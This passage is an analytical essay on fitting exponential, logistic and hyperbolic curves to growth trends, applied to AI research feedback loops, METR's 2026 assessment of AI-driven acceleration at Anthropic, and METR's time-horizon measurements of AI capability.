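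The IEA presents its projections as scenarios of what would follow from particular government policies, not as forecasts. Governments adopted stronger policies than the scenarios assumed, which explains part of the error but not why the projections kept missing in the same direction. Wagenvoort describes similar errors in the models that climate researchers use, some of which limit how fast a technology can grow or how cheap it can become. Nearly all the major models assumed that a solar plant would cost about €1 per watt or more in 2050, but the average cost was already slightly below that in 2019.

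A long-range forecast can remain imprecise after its bias is corrected. Wagenvoort and co-authors forecast that solar will supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, more than twice the world's total electricity generation in 2024. Their 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a 36-fold difference.

### Comparing curves fairly

A fair comparison includes every plausible curve, with and without a ceiling, and measures all their errors on the same scale. A 10% error is 0.1 when the quantity is 1, but 1 when the quantity is 10. If a forecaster minimises squared errors in the original units, the second error counts 100 times as much as the first. On a log scale the two count equally, so one curve's score in the original units can't be meaningfully compared with another's on a log scale.

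The scale used to fit a curve should match the kind of error in the data. In Wagenvoort's simulations, errors were roughly proportional to size at first. When he fitted logistic curves in the original units instead, using data that had reached only 5% of the ceiling, the middle half of his ceiling estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

The next step is to penalise extra parameters. The exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling always fits at least as well. A common remedy is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which has this form for short records:

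n ln(S/n) + 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of quantities estimated from the data, including the size of the errors. Lower scores are better. For the nine simulated measurements, the logistic curve's closer fit lowers its score by 1.6, but its extra parameter raises it by 7.2. The exponential therefore scores 5.6 points better, even though the data came from a logistic curve.

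A forecaster can weight each curve in proportion to e^(−score/2), which gives the exponential 94% of the weight and the logistic 6%. These weights measure how well each curve is likely to predict more data of the same kind, not the probability that a ceiling exists. The weighted forecast for year 30 is about 5,500, but the true size is 99.

A more direct test is a hindcast, which holds out the latest data and checks how well each curve predicts them. Repeating it from several starting dates keeps one unusual year from deciding the result. Meade notes in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* that the curve that fits best does not necessarily forecast best. He and Islam select models by their fit and their accuracy in predicting one step ahead, then combine the forecasts.

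Combining forecasts helps when the curves err in opposite directions. For year 10 of the simulated trend, the exponential forecast is 18.8 and the best-fitting logistic forecast is 15.1. Their simple average is 16.9, which happens to be the true value, while an average using Akaike weights is 18.6. Simple averages are often hard to beat when a record is too short to estimate good weights.

A hold-out test cannot detect a change that has not started. If growth stayed exponential through the held-out years, the test will favour the exponential, however close growth is to its ceiling. The doomsday equation for world population would have passed a test on total population as late as 1994.

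### Alexander's argument about timing

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander agrees with a common criticism of exponential forecasts, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that this helps very little in predicting when the curve will bend. His examples include the solar projections, a disputed fit to AI time horizons, and United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing just after the latest data.

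Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend in a trend is to understand the process behind it. An engineer might have calculated the top speed of a type of jet engine. When forecasters lack such knowledge, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

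t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, so T was 7 and the chance of the trend ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The same formula gives a 50% chance of it ending within seven years and a 75% chance within 21, so it gives little reason to expect the trend to continue for decades.

The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. Alexander describes seven more years as the average, but in this formula seven years is the median and the average is infinite. If the average remaining life were seven years, the same family of distributions would give a 40% chance of the trend ending within two years. Under the original formula, dating the AI trend from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, lowers the 22% to 12.5%.

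A more serious objection to Lindy's law is that trends may not have the lifetimes it assumes. The waves of progress in chip density that Burg and Ausubel measured typically lasted about six years before stalling. Five years into such a wave, Lindy's law predicts five more, but the earlier waves suggest about one. The law also treats the present as a random moment in a trend's life, which it may not be, because people tend to start arguing about a trend once it has become impressive.

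Alexander's examples also all involve people who expected a bend too early. Others expected one too late or not at all. Processor clock speeds stalled in 2004 after decades of growth, and the doomsday equation failed because the population growth rate stopped rising. Hubbert forecast the 1970 peak in American oil production fairly accurately, using an independent estimate of the ceiling. So Alexander is right that knowing a ceiling exists is not enough to date the bend, but his examples don't show that bends usually come later than forecasters expect.

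In the discussion *all exponentials are eventually s curves* on the forum LessWrong, one participant defends the exponential as a simple local model that is useful even though it will eventually fail. Another replies that an S-curve is hardly more complicated, and that the exponential gives no indication of when it will fail. The defence works for short forecasts, but the reply matters more for long ones. However, an S-curve fitted to early data is likely to place the bend too early.

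### Forecasting without a known mechanism

For forecasts over a period much shorter than the historical record, a constant growth rate is a reasonable default, with error bands that widen over time as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. The data can justify a different curve if that curve repeatedly predicts held-out data more accurately.

For longer horizons, a forecaster needs to consider several curves and give a range of dates for when the trend will bend. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound if the slowdown starts gently, and as an upper bound if it starts strongly while the quantity is still small.

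They also warn against applying Lindy's law to size. Early estimates of a ceiling tend towards twice the current level, as if the trend were halfway up. But an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway is one of the least likely places for the trend to be. They accept using the law cautiously to estimate the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known.

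Even a moderate range of possible end dates for a trend implies a huge range of final sizes. Suppose a quantity has grown at a continuously compounded 30% a year for ten years, and we know nothing else about it. Lindy's law gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that this growth ends within 3.3, 10 and 30 years, respectively. By those dates the quantity would have grown another 2.7-fold, 20-fold and 8,100-fold.

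## Whether progress makes further progress easier or harder

A forecaster who understands what drives a trend can do better than Lindy's law. For AI, the most disputed driver is AI itself. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. But each improvement also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find, which makes the next one harder to find. The feedback exponent r is above 1 if the first effect is larger and below 1 if the second is.

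Jones's equation for ideas, dA/dt = γS^λA^φ, includes the effects of both research labour and past progress. A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research labour, and λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If φ is written as 1 − β, the growth rate of A is γS^λA^(−β), where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a technology that has become four times as good improves at half its former percentage rate.

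### The exponent when AI supplies the labour

Ord takes his version of Jones's equation for AI researchers from a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI systems do research as well as people can. A is their efficiency, meaning how much of this work they do per unit of computing power. While computing power stays fixed, labour rises in step with A, and the exponent φ + λ becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

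Growth is sub-exponential if λ is below β, exponential if they are equal, and hyperbolic if λ is above β.

If λ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers, which raises research output by 41%. If β is 0.7, the next doubling needs 62% more research output than the last, so it takes longer. If β is 0.3, it needs only 23% more, so it comes sooner.

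In the table, efficiency starts at 1 and at first improves at a rate of threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives that figure for AI software over the past decade and cites an estimate of sixfold a year for modern models.

| β, with λ = 0.5 | r | Growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
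| 0.7 | 0.8 | Sub-exponential | 2.7 | 13 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Exponential | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Hyperbolic | 3.5 | 217 | infinite after 4.6 years |

Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

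### Estimating λ and β from past research

When a technology's growth rate g is constant while research effort grows at a rate n, Jones's equation requires λn = βg. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ratio λ/β as g/n without knowing λ or β separately. If the technology has improved faster than research effort has grown, λ is greater than β.

Chips pass this test easily. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, so λ is about five times β. The ratio is roughly 5 to 7 across their narrower and broader counts of the industry's research, and still 2.6 when only Intel's research is counted. For the economy as a whole, they put β at about 3.1 if λ is 1, so ideas get harder to find much too fast for this loop to accelerate.

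A better chip design adds no research labour until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. Better software can run immediately on existing computers, so the software feedback loop could be much faster. But its exponent is harder to estimate, because AI research needs computers for experiments as well as researchers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × E^0.45. L is research labour, human or AI, and E is the computing power for experiments. If a company's research staff doubles every year and its experimental computing power grows 3.75-fold, its combined research input grows 2.65-fold a year. The 3.75-fold rate is what Genewein and colleagues' figures for cheaper hardware and higher spending imply for computing in general. If this research input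 keeps efficiency growing threefold a year, β is ln(2.65)/ln(3), or 0.89. If efficiency grows sixfold, β is 0.54.

If AI takes over all the labour while computing power stays fixed, labour rises in proportion to A, which contributes 0.55 to the exponent. Experiments contribute the other 0.45 if better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs in the same proportion, because the same computers can then run more of them, but not if useful experiments have to be as large as ever.

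| Past growth in efficiency | β | r if experiments stay as costly | r if experiments get cheaper in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Sixfold a year | 0.54 | 1.01 | 1.46 |

The staffing figure is invented, but a more accurate one would not remove the spread. Uncertainty about past software progress and the cost of experiments is enough to put r anywhere from well below 1 to well above it. Nobody has measured r well enough to say confidently whether AI research will produce hyperbolic growth.

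### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence that a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI development, has started. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, training records, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

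METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce the models themselves.

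The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) also caution that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

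Outsiders can't check the most important steps in the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence can be interpreted in several ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. Public evidence therefore gives some support for the doubling, but the 80% is a judgement by well-informed people whose reasons have not been published.

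Anthropic's own public account may err in the other direction. METR said that the company's August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration then under way. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

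### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra explains this using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. At twice that pace, it would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, software efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is about 3.3 times its old pace on a log scale. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3.

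Labour is also only one input to software. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress varies as the square root of labour, so speeding it up two or three times takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers working faster also use up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth much more than hiring nine extra people per researcher.

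Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate well. But estimates of the increase in labour needed for a doubling vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier Anthropic model, guesses that about 5 times would be enough and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about 8. Anthropic had said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, which the Redwood post reads as about 40 times. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold gain cannot by itself explain the doubling that METR found.

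### Experiments, computing power and training time

The main argument against an accelerating loop is that AI can't multiply some of the inputs it needs. An AI system can propose a thousand ideas overnight, but if a company only has enough computers to test ten of them, it won't learn whether the rest work. Training a new model also takes months however quickly its designers work, so each cycle of the main loop takes at least that long.

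A ten-week research project might consist of 7.5 weeks of thinking and coding and 2.5 weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 3.25 weeks, about 3.1 times as fast as before. However good AI becomes, the project can't take less than 2.5 weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 4. Cotra's square-root model has no such limit.

| Speed of research labour | Speed-up with a fixed wait for experiments | Speed-up in the square-root model |
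|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 32 |

The two models give almost the same result for a tenfold gain in labour, which is about Cotra's estimate for Anthropic today, but completely different results for larger gains. With a fixed wait, extra labour eventually adds nothing. The exponent falls to 1 − β and growth becomes sub-exponential, even if r was above 1 when AI began to help.

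Tom Davidson, whose model of AI efficiency Ord uses, reaches a similar view of the evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's findings show that the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, and the link from effort to capability slightly stronger. He says the doubling also rules out the strongest bottleneck views about the link from labour to effort, on which extra labour would hardly have helped without faster growth in computing power. He still finds it plausible that bottlenecks will limit progress later, and that many of the best algorithms show their benefits only in larger training runs, which a company with fixed computing power could not carry out. He concludes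 that the loop "could go either way".

Tadepalli argues that computing power has already contributed more than METR allows. METR ruled out training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, tripling both labour and experimental computing power triples software progress, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a log scale. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

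Tadepalli's view conflicts with Davidson's account, which assumes that growth in computing power has not sped up. If Tadepalli is right, the labour-only loop is weaker than the recent record suggests, because part of the speed came from computing power, which the formula r = 1 + λ − β holds fixed. A company can move computers from other uses into research only until research has most of them. After that, more computing power for research has to come from new chips and data centres.

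Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence against an imminent stall at Anthropic, since METR saw internal data that the sceptics have not. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and a year is too short to settle what the loop does in the long run. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, as they usually do in finite systems, but say that nobody knows when this would begin for automated AI research.

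### One step up or a continuing acceleration

If a growth rate doubles once and then stays constant, growth is a steeper exponential and r is still 1. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this may be all that has happened. The best AI models' pace of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not make progress at the frontier four times as fast as it was at the start. Anthropic may have been later to scale up reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, in which a system learns from rewards for successful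 attempts.

This is the best of the sceptical explanations, because OpenAI's break came when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR, with access to Anthropic's unpublished data, thinks AI has since become the main cause. Public test scores can't show which account is right, since both predict a doubling at about the same time.

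In Jones's equation, a one-time increase in researchers' speed raises the pace of progress only temporarily, because faster researchers use up easy ideas sooner and progress drifts back to its old rate. If a single jump in labour doubled the pace in the software example above, where efficiency grew threefold a year and β was 0.89, and other inputs kept growing as before, the pace would be 44% above its old level after six months and 23% above it after a year. The pace would stay doubled only if AI's contribution kept growing or a new method, such as reinforcement learning, made more easy ideas available.

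A doubled pace can also be an early stage of much faster growth. In Moravec's model of people and computers working together, growth reaches twice the human-only rate just one human-paced doubling time before the singularity. A doubled growth rate is therefore consistent with a temporary jump, a steeper exponential or a hyperbola near its end.

### The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast.

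All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

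Their calculations use several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the staff's self-reported gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

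The first three methods include no further acceleration from automation. The forecast of a superhuman researcher around 2027 therefore requires only that the recent pace continue, not that r be above 1. Davidson draws the same distinction. He treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

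The February date deserves less weight than the others. It comes from the small minority of model runs that had predicted such a fast start, so any error in METR's estimate would affect it. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Their surprise is still some evidence, and they were not alone. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either these forecasters had underestimated how strongly AI helps AI research, or METR's estimate is too high.

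### Measurements that would separate the views

Tests on a fixed task can show how much labour each new model adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and it did not compare either model with unaided work. Repeating it with each new model, on both well-defined tasks and long, poorly defined ones, would replace the staff's own estimates of their gains with measurements.

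An AI company could test the bottleneck argument by giving similar research teams the same AI assistance but different amounts of experimental computing power. If the teams with more computing power progress much faster, and extra AI labour does little for the others, a limit like the fixed wait is close. Researchers could estimate β directly from yearly figures for labour, experimental computing power and software efficiency. The same figures would show whether Anthropic's researchers got extra computing power, as Tadepalli argues, or sped up without it, as Davidson assumes.

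The pace of progress over the next few generations of models would help show whether the speed-up was a single step or a continuing acceleration. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted reinforcement learning late, its pace should stay near twice the old rate or fall, and OpenAI, which made that change in 2024, should show no second break in its trend. If AI labour is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising at every company that uses AI heavily in its research, even when its computing power grows no faster than before.

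## Which curve AI capability follows

The trend in METR's measurements of AI time horizons is probably the most debated in AI. Forecasters have fitted an exponential, a logistic curve and a hyperbola to the same few dozen data points, and their forecasts differ widely.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A test score can't exceed 100%, so it levels off however much the systems taking the test improve. METR avoids this by measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. It pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and times how long they take. It runs each AI system on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

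GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people that long. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the work, so someone who already knew the project would need less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

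Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the time horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little over threefold growth a year. Extending the trend, they forecast that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects the logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because early data can't locate a ceiling. The second reason is sound, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

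Growth has since turned out to be faster than a doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend from several starting dates.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
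| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, so the trend bends upwards on a log scale. The choice of tasks exaggerates the bend. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, it cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. But the old tasks show the same pattern, so the revision explains only part of the bend.

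METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks because METR's measurements above 16 hours had become unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

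The pace may have settled at this faster rate. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put growth since the original paper at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every 3.5 months. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time would have been clearly shorter by November. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks, but it does not support the idea that growth is still speeding up.

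Comparing 2026 results with a forecast made in advance gives evidence against the original rate. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would put the best time horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A time horizon of a working week in November is at the top of her range and about twice what the seven-month doubling predicted.

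### A logistic fit and the ceiling it implies

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

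A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point is enough to estimate the ceiling. In METR's original figures, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

| System | Date | Time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
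|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes on the old tasks, 320 on the new | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about 40 hours | 12 |

METR published its figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but that measurement was too imprecise to refute the paper's 200-minute ceiling on its own. Its 95% range on the old tasks was 110 to 1,268 minutes. The measurement for Opus 4.6 did refute the ceiling, since its range began at 5.3 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to 5.2 hours.

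Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's time horizon as the product of its base ability and a factor for its ability to reason at length, both of which follow logistic curves. Base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Extending METR's exponential from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gives about 5.5 hours by July 2026. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so after that July each factor can grow less than twofold and their product less than fourfold, to at most 22 hours.

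A 40-hour horizon in November is well above this limit. The change of tasks could explain part of the gap, but the limit is also generous, because base ability should have been close to its ceiling by then.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and did not claim to have a firm forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible if new breakthroughs keep coming. That condition makes their general idea difficult to test, because if growth continues, a defender can always say that another breakthrough has added another S-curve. The idea becomes testable only with a limit on the number of breakthroughs, as in the model with two.

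### Errors in minutes and errors on a log scale

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fits its exponential on a log scale. This choice can reverse the ranking of two curves, so the figures of 27 and 340 are not decisive. Suppose one curve puts a 5-minute system at 10 minutes and gets a 170-minute system exactly right, while another gets the 5-minute system right and puts the 170-minute one at 187. The first curve has the smaller squared error in minutes (25 against 289), but the second has the smaller squared error in natural logarithms (0.009 against 0.48).

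When errors are measured in minutes, the systems of 2025 almost entirely determine how well a curve fits. For example, one logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. It gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a time horizon of about six seconds. METR's original estimate was 5.4 minutes, so the curve is too low by a factor of about 50. Yet this error adds only 28 to the sum of squared errors, which was about 410 for all 15 systems. The curve fits the earlier years very badly, even though it fits the last year of the record well.

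Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how misleading the scores can be. When they let base ability and reasoning both grow exponentially, the squared error was 2,875, eight times that of METR's plain exponential. But the plain exponential is a special case of that model, in which reasoning contributes nothing, so the larger model could not do noticeably worse if both were fitted and scored the same way. The most likely reason for its poor score is that they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks but measured its error in minutes. They acknowledge that these comparisons are unfair.

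A similar mistake can make the same data seem to support a singularity instead of a ceiling, depending on which curve the forecaster fits most closely to the latest points. A 2025 claim that a hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential failed because it compared curves fitted on different error scales. A hyperbola rises mostly at the end, so if errors are measured in minutes, it can fit better simply by passing close to the two or three newest systems. An exponential fitted on a log scale gives those systems no extra weight, so it fits poorly when errors are measured in minutes.

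### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem with repeated hindcasts that score every curve on the same scale. The researchers tested eight curves by how well they predicted the next six months of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

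On the first three measures, progress had sped up. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A straight line on a log scale is an exponential, so for time horizons this means one exponential followed by a steeper one.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a system only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may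 not have sped up.

The choice of curves limits what the tests can show. None of the eight has a ceiling, so a trend that was starting to level off would appear at most as a line with a shallower second half. The tests also leave out an ordinary hyperbola. Epoch AI fits its hyperbolic curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon itself grows like e^(b/(t₀ − t)), far faster than any inverse power of the time left until t₀. A curve that rises to infinity more slowly could have fit better, and the tests would not have revealed it.

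Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on each measure, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a specific growth rate. The tests give good evidence for a speed-up around 2024 but don't show whether it was a single step or part of a continuing acceleration. This is also the main disagreement about its causes.

### The shortening doublings of *AI 2027*

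The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that the acceleration would continue, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s, infinitely many doublings take D/s months in total. The table shows invented cases in which the first doubling takes four months.

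| Each doubling is shorter by | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 3 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | never |
| 5% | 9-fold | 124-fold | 3,200-fold | 80 months |
| 10% | 10-fold | 415-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 40 months |
| 15% | 13-fold | 18,000-fold | infinite | 27 months |

After a year, the case with 10% cuts is only about 30% ahead of the plain exponential, which is less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon. As with r, a small change in s greatly changes the date of the singularity.

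The curve in *AI 2027* was above the measured data early on. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter pointed out that it had the best system succeeding at four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes at that success rate. Reaching four hours by December would have required almost tenfold growth in less than five months, while one doubling every 3.5 months would have brought the figure to about one hour.

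*AI 2027* overestimated how quickly time horizons would grow, but it had AI speeding up AI research too late. Mowshowitz notes that the doubled pace of progress METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. Time horizons may be a poor guide to how much AI helps researchers.

### One trend as a line, an exponential and an S-curve

All these arguments rely on plotting the time horizon, but other measures of the same progress can follow a different kind of curve. Chess players and people who compare chatbots head to head use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, ignoring draws. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

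| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. All three descriptions are exactly right, and nothing about how the program plays makes one more correct than the others.

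METR's calculation has the same structure. The logarithm of the odds that a system completes a given task rises linearly with the logarithm of its time horizon. If the horizon grows exponentially, the system's score on one-hour tasks follows an S-curve, and its ability, measured in log-odds, rises linearly. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a similar statistical model, so a steady yearly gain in points is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons.

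Someone who reports steady progress on an index and someone who reports exponential progress in task length may therefore disagree only about which measure to plot. This doesn't justify the logistic curve Ge and colleagues fitted, because they put the ceiling on the time horizon itself.

### What a minute of task length is worth

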